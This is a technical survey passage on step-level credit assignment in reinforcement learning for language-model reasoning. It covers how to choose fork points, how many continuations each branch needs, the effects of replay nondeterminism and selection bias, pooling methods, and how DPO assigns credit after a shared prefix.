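Branching requires some uncertainty, since a position where the model always writes the same token has no alternatives to compare. But the uncertainty is often only about wording. When a model chooses evenly among "So", "Thus" and "Hence", the entropy is 1.10 nats, though the choice hardly affects the answer. When it writes the right digit 95% of the time and one that makes the answer wrong 5% of the time, the entropy is only 0.20 nats. A rule that branches where entropy is highest would therefore choose the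 position where only the wording varies. It would also miss confident mistakes, where the model misreads the problem in the same way on nearly every attempt.

### Searching for the step where success drops

The alternative is to use continuations to find where to branch. OmegaPRM, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024), uses binary search to find the first error in a failed chain. In a 16-step chain, the trainer samples several continuations from the end of step 8. If at least one succeeds, the search treats the first eight steps as sound and moves to step 12. Otherwise, it moves back to step 4. The search takes four rounds, so at eight continuations per round it needs 32 continuations, compared with 120 for testing all 15 intermediate prefixes.

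The search relies on the chance of success falling to about zero at the error and staying there. In the counting problem, the model still succeeds 40% of the time after writing the wrong count. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁸ = 0.98, so the search almost always misses this error and selects a later step, after which the model no longer recovers. On hard problems, the search can instead select a step before the real error. If an error-free prefix leads to a correct answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, and the search then places the error too early.

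Pivotal token search, from the technical report on Microsoft's Phi-4 model (2024), looks for individual tokens that raise the chance of success as well as those that lower it. It estimates this chance at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it cuts the stretch in two and repeats the test on each half, down to single tokens. The search misses a slip that lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.2 if a repair in the same stretch brings it back to 0.6, because the chance is then the same at both ends. Sampling noise also changes which tokens pass the threshold from one run to the next.

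*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the advantage of every step directly from sampled continuations. The method, Guided Pivotal Optimization, then keeps the step with the highest advantage and branches right after it. In the museum chain, only the ticket multiplication has a positive advantage, so the method branches just before the bad subtraction, which is the ideal place.

The best step need not be next to the worst one, though. If a good idea in step 2 adds 0.30 and a slip in step 9 subtracts 0.50, the method branches after step 2. The model then rewrites six sound steps along with the slip, and the credit covers all seven steps. The scan also takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations at each of 17 steps produces 136 partial responses before training has any new examples.

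Yu and colleagues report gains across seven datasets and five training algorithms, and an advantage over random resets. Their theory adds little to these results. They bound the average gap between the trained policies and the best one, but the bound as printed grows with the number of training rounds. For any chain of two or more steps, it already exceeds the maximum reward, and the gap can never be larger than that.

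### A step the model names as its first error

Asking the model to locate its own error takes far less compute. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the second method of Samanta and colleagues, differs from RRPO only in how it chooses the step. The trainer shows the model its own failed chain with numbered steps, tells it that the answer is wrong, and asks for the step where the error originated. The new continuations start just before that step. In the coding runs, 98% of the replies from one model were just the step number, and the replies added about 0.04% to the tokens used in training.

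They base their case for aiming resets on Conservative Policy Iteration, an algorithm that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 together with the performance difference lemma. The algorithm draws prefixes at random from the model's own chains, tries a random next step at each, and lets the current policy finish the chain. It uses the results to derive a greedy policy, which always takes the step that looks best. The new policy follows the greedy one with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise, so the prefixes it produces stay close to those already measured.

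Call a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least $\tau$, and let $p$ be the share of improvable prefixes in the model's own chains. Suppose there is next to nothing to gain elsewhere. Averaged over random prefixes, the guaranteed gain from acting greedily is then about $\tau p$. An oracle that recognizes improvable prefixes lets the trainer sample only those, where the gain is at least $\tau$. The bound on the noise per sample is the same in both cases, and detecting a signal takes a number of samples proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the signal. With $H$ steps, a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$ per step, and $N_0$ for everything that the two cases share, the theorem gives:

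| | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets | $N_0/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR_{\max})$ |
| Resets chosen by the oracle | $N_0/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR_{\max})$ |

If one prefix in ten is improvable, the oracle cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100 and makes the guaranteed improvement five times larger. If more than half are improvable, the guaranteed improvement is smaller with the oracle than without it, because the oracle's guarantee has a worse constant.

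The factor of $1/p^2$ has limited generality. To show that random resets need that many samples, Samanta and colleagues construct a problem in which every action earns the same constant reward except one, which earns slightly more. All the noise in their estimator comes from that constant. Subtracting it first, as GRPO in effect does with the group average, reduces the oracle's advantage in this problem to a factor of $1/p$. The theorem also covers only a single update, and $N_0$ grows with the number of possible next steps, which is extremely large for free text. Only the ratio between the two rows applies to language models, and even that assumes an oracle that takes almost no compute to consult.

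A model that correctly names its first error may also identify an error after a prefix that the oracle would not count as improvable. In the version of the counting problem where the model writes the correct count nine times in ten, the wrong count is a first error. But the best available step has an advantage of only +0.02, so the prefix before the count is not improvable with $\tau=0.05$.

### What self-chosen resets achieved

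Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct for two passes over 400 olympiad mathematics problems, using low-rank adapters (small add-on weight matrices) rather than full training. Each method used about eight responses per prompt. SRPO used four for fresh attempts and four for continuations from one self-chosen prefix. This split did better on most benchmarks than using all eight for continuations. The evaluation covered ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning, with three training seeds per method.

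By their count, SRPO came first on seven of the ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo, while random resets were comparable to GRPO. The individual scores are less tidy. These are accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random resets | Self-chosen resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
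| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| Qwen, commonsense | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |
| OLMo, commonsense | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |

On physics and commonsense, random resets beat GRPO by more than 10 points with Qwen but trailed it by 8 to 15 points with OLMo. The description "comparable to GRPO" averages over these opposite results. Both results are uncertain because they come from three seeds, with standard deviations as large as 25.7 points.

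The olympiad row fits the credit assignment explanation less well. Its problems are the kind the models trained on, yet no method improved on untrained Qwen there. With OLMo, self-chosen resets scored 24.8 and random resets 26.1. A 19-point gain in physics after training on mathematics, with no gain in mathematics, could come from something other than better-placed credit, such as more reliable answer formatting.

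A coding experiment with OLMo gives clearer evidence. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster and ended with higher ones. It used 8% more tokens than GRPO but took 1.5 times as long to train, because the second group can't start until the first has produced a failure. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the result measures how fast the model learned those problems.

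Samanta and colleagues also checked the self-chosen points in this experiment, using Claude Opus 4.5 to judge where each chain failed. About half the points were at or before the true error. When the model continued from these points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the prefix already contained the error. Part of that difference may come from the problems themselves, since a model probably locates its errors better on problems that it finds easier to fix. SRPO's resets also fell mostly in the early middle of the chain, whereas random resets were spread evenly. A random baseline restricted to the same early positions would separate the benefit of finding the error from the benefit of going back further.

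### When the model has no better step to offer

Branching at the right step does not help if none of the model's own alternatives work. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows this on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. In its method, intervention training, the model compares its failed chain with a reference solution, often written by a person, then identifies the first incorrect step and writes a single replacement for it. The method discards replacements that contain the final answer.

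They then let the model continue from several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 of 334 | 0.098% |
| Steps before the first error | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same steps plus the faulty one | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same steps plus the replacement | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same steps plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

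On problems this hard, finding the error helps less than knowing what to replace it with. Resampling from just before the error succeeded hardly more often than leaving the error in, and no more often than starting over. Supplying the replacement step raised the success rate about twentyfold, but most of that gain disappeared without the reference solution.

The replacement also changes what the comparison measures. The replacement's author had seen a solution, so it is not a sample of what the model would write from that prefix. A policy-gradient update therefore cannot simply treat the difference in success as an advantage. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by first training the model to imitate the sound prefix and its replacement, then running ordinary reinforcement learning. After both stages, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14 points higher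 than the original model's.

### Branching one step too late

About half of SRPO's resets came after the true error. The counting problem shows how such a reset affects training. As before, the model writes the wrong count half the time and corrects it two times in three. Suppose one response gives 41 instead of 42 and ultimately fails, and the trainer branches just after the wrong count instead of just before it.

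| Fork | Next step | Chance of success | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the count | Writes 42 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Before the count | Writes 41 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| After writing 41 | Corrects it to 42 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| After writing 41 | Carries on with 41 | 0 | −0.40 |

Training on the late fork rewards the correction. The update skips the shared prefix, which contains the wrong count, so the model keeps writing 41 as often as before. Once it has learned to correct the slip every time, it succeeds 60% of the time after either count, so comparing branches from a fork before the count no longer reveals the mistake.

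This matters little to someone who only wants right answers, because the overall success rate rises from 50% to 60%, just as it would if the model had stopped writing 41. But half of the chains now contain a false line and a correction. Comparing outcomes can no longer remove them, although a person labelling steps would still mark the line as wrong.

Choosing the most informative fork by maximizing the spread $S$ makes this worse. The spread is 0.01 before the count and 0.08 after the slip, so the method picks the late fork. If the model never corrects the slip, every late continuation fails, all scores in the group are equal, and the update is zero. In the coding runs of Samanta and colleagues, between 65% and 88% of the groups with a shared prefix had identical outcomes and contributed nothing.

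Branching too early is a milder mistake than branching too late. The model rewrites some sound steps and the credit spreads over them, but the update can still change the tokens that caused the error. When the error's location is in doubt, it therefore makes sense to branch a step or two before the suspected point. Going back to the start gives up the benefit of branching, particularly in long chains. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors in failed olympiad-level chains came after the 50th step.

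Late forks are common because errors often become visible well after they occur. A checker that reads forward checks whether each step follows from the steps before it. A plausible misreading can pass that test, and the first step to fail may be a later one that relies on it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second test of whether a step can support the next one. Where the two tests disagree, the method splits the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then has a language model list up to five candidate origins of the error, rewrites each in turn, and uses the results to choose one.

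The new method's gain over forward checking grew with the length of the dependencies. On a synthetic addition task with Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 98.4% against 99.4% for forward checking at the shallowest setting, and 56.5% against 46.6% at the deepest. On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, it found the first error in 40.0% of the flawed chains, against 27.6% for forward checking, but it cleared only 71.1% of the sound chains, against 81.8%. A trainer who searches only failed chains can mostly ignore these false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the located errors, and the new method still missed many errors.

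### Forks that occur by chance

Independent responses to the same prompt sometimes begin with exactly the same tokens, which creates a fork without extra generation. *LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova et al., 2026) uses such forks to train models that answer questions about speech recordings or translate them. It samples eight responses, as GRPO would, and selects two high-surprisal token positions some distance apart. At each position, it groups the responses whose preceding tokens match exactly. If a group has at least two responses, it uses their average reward to estimate the value of their shared prefix.

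Suppose four of eight responses share a prefix, and three of those four are right. The prefix then has an estimated value of 0.75. If half of all eight responses are right, the tokens leading up to the end of the prefix get the gain over the whole batch plus the gain over the previous retained prefix, divided by the square root of the number of responses that share the prefix: (0.25 + 0.25)/√4 = 0.25. The division keeps a passage that occurs in four responses from counting four times. If the four responses share no further prefix, the tokens after it get (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.75) = 0.75 in a right response and −1.25 in a wrong one, before a final normalization.

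Surprisal is meant to counter a bias toward early positions. Two responses that share their first 20 tokens also share their first 10, so the number of matches cannot increase with depth. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that a rule that maximizes matches will therefore choose the shallowest positions, which may contain only stock phrases.

But selecting by surprisal introduces its own, smaller bias. Suppose all eight responses share a prefix after which the model makes a rare mistake 10% of the time, and the trainer inspects that position only when at least one response contains the mistake. In those batches, about 18% of the responses contain it on average, so the prefix looks worse than it is. The proof that the value estimates are unbiased doesn't cover this case because it assumes the prefix is fixed in advance.

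The method beat GRPO in every matched comparison, by 1.9 to 8.7 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Selecting four, six or eight positions gave worse results than selecting two, though that test used a single seed. Of roughly 79,000 attempts to find a fork, 85% produced a group whose members had different rewards. This is easy to achieve when the reward depends on exact wording, because almost any change of phrase changes the score.

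Exact matching is much less suited to reasoning chains. It separates "The tickets cost 144 dollars" from "Tickets cost 144 dollars", and with a right-or-wrong reward, any difference in reward between those two groups is mostly luck. Matches also quickly become rare. In the speech tasks, 90% of the forks came within the first 14 to 39 tokens, which covers much of a 20- or 30-token answer but only the opening of a reasoning chain. If two responses agree on each token with a probability of 0.95, they still match after 40 tokens 13% of the time, but after 200 tokens only about four times in 100,000. Gerogiannis and colleagues leave long-form reasoning out of scope.

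Agent runs can reach the same state even when their texts differ. GiGPO, a training method for agents, compares the returns of runs that share a state. *My FAULT* (2026) points out that, as a side effect, this penalizes a failed run at every state that a successful run of the same task also reached. An agent that searches the right room and picks up the right object, but then puts it in the wrong place, can lose credit for the search too.

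## How many continuations each branch needs

Once a trainer has chosen a fork, the next decision is how many times to finish each branch. Finishing each one once is the cheapest option, but it reveals very little. In the counting problem, step A leads to a right answer 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. One continuation of each gives these results:

- Only A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
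- Only B succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- Both succeed or both fail with probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48.

Nearly half the pairs tie. Of the rest, 0.36/0.52 = 69% favour the better step and 31% favour the worse one. If the success rates are 55% and 45%, only 60% of the untied pairs are right. More continuations help, though slowly:

| Continuations per branch | Ties, 60% against 40% | Untied comparisons that favour the better step | The same, 55% against 45% |
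|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | 23% | 77% | 65% |
| 16 | 7% | 90% | 74% |
| 48 | 1% | 98% | 85% |

Throwing away ties also changes what the remaining pairs measure. Suppose the two steps have success rates of 2% and 1%. About 97% of single pairs tie, but 67% of the rest favour the better step, almost the same share as when the success rates are 60% and 40%. A trainer who keeps only the untied pairs therefore can't tell a gap of one percentage point from a gap of twenty.

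### The price of a clear answer

With $K$ continuations per branch and success rates $p$ and $q$, the standard error of the estimated gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{K}}.$$

Setting the true gap equal to two standard errors and solving for $K$ gives

$$K=\frac{4\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}.$$

If the two branches have success rates of 60% and 40%, each needs 4 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 48 continuations. At 55% and 45%, each needs 4 × 0.495 / 0.01 = 198. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

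Two standard errors is a modest target. If the true gap is exactly that large, the estimate still falls short of two standard errors about half the time. To clear the bar 80% of the time takes nearly twice as many continuations. The token counts below are for a fork halfway through a 20,000-token chain, where each continuation writes another 10,000 tokens:

| Success rates | Continuations per branch for two standard errors | Tokens, both branches | Continuations per branch to clear the bar 80% of the time | Tokens, both branches |
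|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 11 | 0.2 million | 21 | 0.4 million |
| 60% and 40% | 48 | 1 million | 95 | 1.9 million |
| 55% and 45% | 198 | 4 million | 389 | 7.8 million |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 798 | 16 million | 1,566 | 31 million |

Ten continuations were enough for each museum branch, because the gap of 0.8 has a standard error of only 0.13. Very hard problems need far more because the gap between branches is small. Telling a 2% success rate from a 1% one takes about 1,180 continuations per branch. Long chains also need more compute, because each continuation takes more to generate and a single step tends to change the success rate less.

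Most studies use too few continuations to detect anything but large gaps in success rate. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 per sentence, which makes a gap of 0.14 equal to two standard errors when the success rates are near one half. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used 50 per step and calculated that comparing two neighbouring prefixes would then detect a jump of about 0.28 with 80% probability. Detecting a jump of 0.1 with the same probability would take 392 continuations per step.

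These figures are for one fork. Scanning a whole chain multiplies them by the number of positions, and total tokens grow with the square of the chain's length, because a longer chain has both more positions and longer continuations. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 64 continuations from each token position in 1,610 short mathematics solutions, stopping early where a chain looked beyond recovery. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about two and a half per solution.

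### Replaying a prefix does not restore the model exactly

The formulas assume that feeding a prefix back into the model recreates the state in which it generated the next token, but the numbers inside the model differ slightly. Computers round when they add, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of requests a server handles together and with whether the model processes the prefix all at once or generates it token by token. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the continuation.

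Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on credit. The study used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and the smaller Phi-4-mini. A model wrote eight responses to each problem. In each response, Matteson selected up to five tokens where the model's favourite candidate was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and estimated the gap between the token the model wrote, $a$, and the best alternative, $a'$:

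$$\hat A=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(s,a,c_k)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(s,a',c'_k).$$

Here $s$ is the prefix, $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are sampled continuations, and $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right. Matteson ran every comparison three times with the same random seeds:

1. The exact pass resumed from the internal state that the server had cached while the model wrote the original response.
2. The replica pass submitted the identical requests again.
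3. The re-feed pass cleared the cache and supplied the prefix as fresh text, as most credit methods do, including VinePPO.

Disagreement between the exact pass and the replica gives a noise floor. The table shows how often the estimate's sign differed from its sign in the exact pass, counting zero as a third sign. It leaves out tokens whose estimate was zero in all three passes.

| Model and setting | Re-feed differs | Replica differs | Excess, in points |
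|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 |
| Qwen, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
| Qwen, K = 1, most likely token each time | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| GRPO-trained Qwen, K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 |

The excess depends partly on the counting rule, which includes a token if re-feeding alone makes its estimate nonzero. This happened more often than with the replica. Counting only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the exact pass reduces the excess to 7–21 points.

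Few estimates switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse, only 0.5% to 6.2% under re-feeding and 0% to 5.9% in the replica. Most of the changes were to or from exactly zero, which happens easily because four continuations per branch let an estimate change only in steps of 0.25. The average shift was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006), so quantities that average over many tokens are largely unaffected.

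Lists of "critical" tokens vary from one pass to the next, even when the passes are identical. Matteson listed every token with an estimated gap of at least 0.5 in either direction, then measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of tokens on both by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 between the exact and re-feed passes, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between two identical passes.

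The cause was the order of the additions. Matteson repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add in the same order however the server groups its requests. All three passes then agreed on every estimate. This check covered one model and ten problems.

All three passes used the same seeds, so these rates exclude sampling noise, which is often larger. If two branches have success rates of 60% and 40%, and each gets four continuations, two runs with fresh seeds would disagree about 60% of the time by the same measure. So a trainer who draws new continuations anyway loses little by re-feeding the text. The problem is more serious for someone who wants to reproduce a particular comparison or call a particular token decisive.

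The study is also narrow. Its problems are easy by current standards, its models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and it used one version of one inference engine on one type of GPU. It covers only tokens where the model was nearly undecided. It included only one re-feed pass, so the repeatability of re-feeding is unknown. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's internal state. The experiments did not use the tool, but it is close to one of the study's recommended remedies.

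### The largest gaps are partly luck

Matteson's lists were unstable because selecting extreme estimates also selects large random errors, even with perfect replay. In a hypothetical example, a trainer compares the step the model took with an alternative at each of 100 forks, running 16 continuations per branch. At 95 forks, both steps lead to a right answer half the time. At the other five, the alternative succeeds 60% of the time and the original step 40%. To find harmful steps, the trainer keeps the forks where the alternative has at least six more successes than the original, a gap in success rate of at least 0.375, or just over two standard errors.

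| | Forks that pass, on average | Estimated gap among them | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 forks with no difference | 2.4 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 5 forks with a real difference | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

About seven in ten of the steps listed as harmful are harmless, and they can't be distinguished from the harmful ones from the estimates alone. The average gap for the listed steps is 0.42, but it would fall to 0.06 on fresh continuations. If the trainer uses the original estimates as weights, the updates are on average seven times too large, and most of them penalize harmless steps.

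Atri and Luo (*Expanding LLM Reasoning*, 2026) found the same kind of shrinkage in real chains. They restarted chains from every step after the first and compared the success rate at the best-looking restart points with the average over all restart points. When they used the same eight continuations to choose and score the best points, the advantage was 14.25 percentage points. When they used four continuations to choose and the other four to score, it was 4.25. Choosing with four continuations is also less accurate than choosing with eight, so luck accounts for only part of the drop.

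Ties can introduce another bias. With four continuations, a step can have only five possible scores, so several steps often share the highest one. Atri and Luo used labels based on such scores to train a model to pick restart points. The model did worse than random placement in all five training runs when they always labelled the earliest tied step as best, but better in all five when they broke ties at random.

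A stricter threshold reduces false discoveries but does not eliminate them. If the pivotal token search in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used a threshold of 0.2 and 16 continuations per prefix, then at a success rate of one half it would still flag 22% of tokens that have no effect. Ko and colleagues adjust the threshold for noise by flagging a token only if the success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. But when the success rate stays near one half, this rule should still falsely flag about one token in 300, and a chain has hundreds or thousands of tokens.

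Their result is convincing because they tested it on new continuations. They took incorrect solutions with at least one flagged token and resampled from just before and just after the first such token. On one set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time without the flagged token and 23% of the time with it. This confirms a large average effect, although some individual tokens may still be false alarms.

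### What pooling can repair

Noise at each fork matters less when a trainer averages over many forks. With 96 continuations, a trainer can complete both branches of one fork 48 times, or both branches of 48 forks once each. If the two branches of every fork have success rates of 60% and 40%, the standard error of the average gap is 0.1 in both cases. Using 48 forks is usually better for training because it covers more situations, but identifying one harmful step takes many continuations at that step.

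Averaging does not remove an error that goes in the same direction at every fork, such as a shorter token limit on one branch or a rule that always favours the earliest step. It can also hide real differences between steps that look alike. Du and colleagues describe two self-checking sentences in the same geometry solution, both beginning "Alternatively, maybe". One left the chance of a right answer unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%, so the average gain of 21 points is far from the effect of either sentence.

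Another kind of pooling combines neighbouring positions in one chain. Du and colleagues divide a chain into stretches where the success rate seems constant, and treat the boundaries as the steps that matter. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 continuations each supplies 1,250 results, enough to detect a jump of 0.1 in the success rate. To test the method, they randomly split the continuations at each position in half, selected steps using one half and checked them using the other. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again. With separate tests at each step, only 10% to 36% passed again, and the effects shrank to between 0.15 and 0.59 of their original size.

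The pooled method fails when the success rate changes gradually. In simulations where the rate rose or fell steadily over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. Comparing split halves cannot reveal this error because the same gradual change appears in both. Du and colleagues estimate that gradual changes like these occur in 2% to 13% of chains, depending on the model and on how they define success.

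In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) also pool neighbouring positions, and they measured how much this reduces the number of continuations needed. They first collected 1.77 billion tokens of continuations for 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, about 9 million tokens per chain. They then tried to recover the same curves from small samples. With one of the models and measurements at every fourth token, smoothing five continuations per position helped as much as collecting five times as many. With 30 per position, it helped as much as collecting 3.3 times as many, and with 100 it made no difference. Around the largest forks, which matter most for credit, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals were too narrow, and contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it.

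*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) blends the value estimate at each step with the estimate at the next. This reduces noise without extra continuations and keeps the estimates unbiased, which is useful for training a PRM. The blending is less suitable for localizing credit. If the next step's estimate has a weight of one quarter, the credit calculated for a step is three quarters of its own advantage plus one quarter of the next step's.

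A PRM learns from many prefixes at once, so it pools evidence across chains. What it learns depends on how the number of successful continuations determines each label. *SCAN* (2025) examines labels that follow the same rule as OmegaPRM's search, which counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. For a step with a 5% success rate, going from four continuations to 48 raises the chance of that label from 19% to 91%, so extra continuations mostly cause steps that rarely succeed to be labeled correct.

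Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM on the number of successes out of 16 continuations. The PRM predicts a success rate and how certain that prediction is, and training maximizes the probability of the observed count. The main addition is the estimate of certainty. They argue that standard training treats a noisy ratio as an exact label, but the standard loss also averages out sampling noise over many similar prefixes. When the PRM was used to choose among 16 answers, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with standard training, averaged over four benchmarks. Part of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalized answers with many uncertain steps.

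### A checklist for branch credit

Zhang proposes a standard card on which researchers declare what a credit estimate measures and what evidence would refute it. For comparisons at a fork, the card and the results above suggest the following:

- Declare the continuation policy and the rest of the protocol, including how the prefix is restored and where the alternative step came from.
- Fix the number of continuations and the selection threshold before looking at the results, and break ties at random.
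- Run some identical branches twice and report how often they disagree. In vLLM, the inference engine that Matteson used, the setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on batch-invariant kernels, at some cost in speed. vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists the supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.
- Report the counts and an interval for every gap. The standard-error formula gives zero when every continuation fails, but a branch that succeeds 31% of the time still fails eight times in a row about 5% of the time.
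- Confirm selected steps on fresh continuations, and use only those to state the size of the effect. In the example with 100 forks, the first pass takes 3,200 continuations. Giving each branch of the three or four selected forks another 48 adds only about 10%.

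## Training on the pairs with a preference loss

DPO is the simplest way to train on a better and a worse branch from the same fork. It needs only the pair and a frozen copy of the model, and it generates no text during training. It assigns credit to every token after the fork unless the trainer truncates the branches.

### What the loss does with a shared prefix

Let $h$ be the text that two responses share after the prompt $x$, and let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be what follows the fork in the preferred response and in the other one. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the amount by which training has changed it splits in two:

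$$\ell_\theta(y_w)=\ell_\theta(h\mid x)+\ell_\theta(z_w\mid x,h),\qquad \ell_\theta(y_l)=\ell_\theta(h\mid x)+\ell_\theta(z_l\mid x,h).$$

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between these sums. The first term cancels, which leaves the margin

$$m=\ell_\theta(z_w\mid x,h)-\ell_\theta(z_l\mid x,h).$$

One step of gradient descent then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_{w,t})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_{l,t})\Big],$$

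where each probability is conditional on all the text before the token. The factor in front is the same for every token after the fork.

Take the museum pair again, with invented log-probabilities:

| Text | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: 24 × 6 = 144 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Branch A: 144 − 20 = 124 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Branch A: 124 ÷ 2 = 62, answer 62 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
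| Branch B: 144 − 20 = 134 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Branch B: 134 ÷ 2 = 67, answer 67 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The totals are +0.3 and −0.3 with the shared line and +0.2 and −0.4 without it, so the margin is 0.6 either way. At $\beta=1$, every token after the fork gets a weight of σ(−0.6) = 0.35. Branch B's halving is correct arithmetic, but the loss lowers its probability with the same weight as it does for the wrong subtraction. If the trainer cuts both branches after the subtraction, the margin is 0.4, the weight is 0.40, and the halving is left out of the loss.

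Tokens with equal weights can still change by different amounts. The direct push on a token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, is the weight times one minus that probability. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the push that a token with probability 0.5 gets. Much of the routine copying after a mistake gets only a small push, but only because it is predictable. An unusual turn of phrase gets as large a push as an equally improbable mistake.

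### Reading token credit out of a trained model

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and show that DPO implicitly learns a value for it. For the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, they derive

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and $V^*$ is the optimal value of a prefix, with the penalty included. The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage. The logits of such a model are therefore a Q-function, up to a constant at each prefix. Comparing the model's probabilities with the reference model's gives each token's credit.

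In the counting problem at $\beta=1$, the penalized value is 0.62 before the count, 0.71 after the right count and 0.52 after the wrong one. The credits are +0.09 and −0.10, and the ideal DPO policy writes the right count 55% of the time instead of 50%.

As before, these credits add up to the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which recovers the ordinary DPO loss. The derivation assumes that both responses start from the same state and run to the end, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to total reward. If the responses stop early, each sum also includes the value of the last prefix. A pair cut after one step therefore fits the theory if its label reflects the value after that step, rather than the reward collected so far.

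A verifier violates the Bradley–Terry assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a correct response with reward 1 should beat an incorrect one with reward 0 in 73% of comparisons, but with a verifier it wins all of them. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. The size of the margins therefore depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, as well as on the values.

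Nor does a finite set of pairs determine which token gets the credit, because each pair constrains only one sum. Starting from the reference model, two different changes would give the museum pair a margin of 0.6:

- The model lowers the log-probability of "144 − 20 = 134" by 0.6.
- The model leaves the subtraction alone and lowers "the answer is 67" by 0.6.

Both models have the same loss on this pair, but the second makes the slip as often as before. If the data covered every possible response with accurate preference rates, only one solution would remain, because the probabilities of whole responses determine the probability of every token. In real data, most prefixes appear only once, so the result depends on how the network generalizes. Cutting off both responses after the subtraction rules out the second solution.

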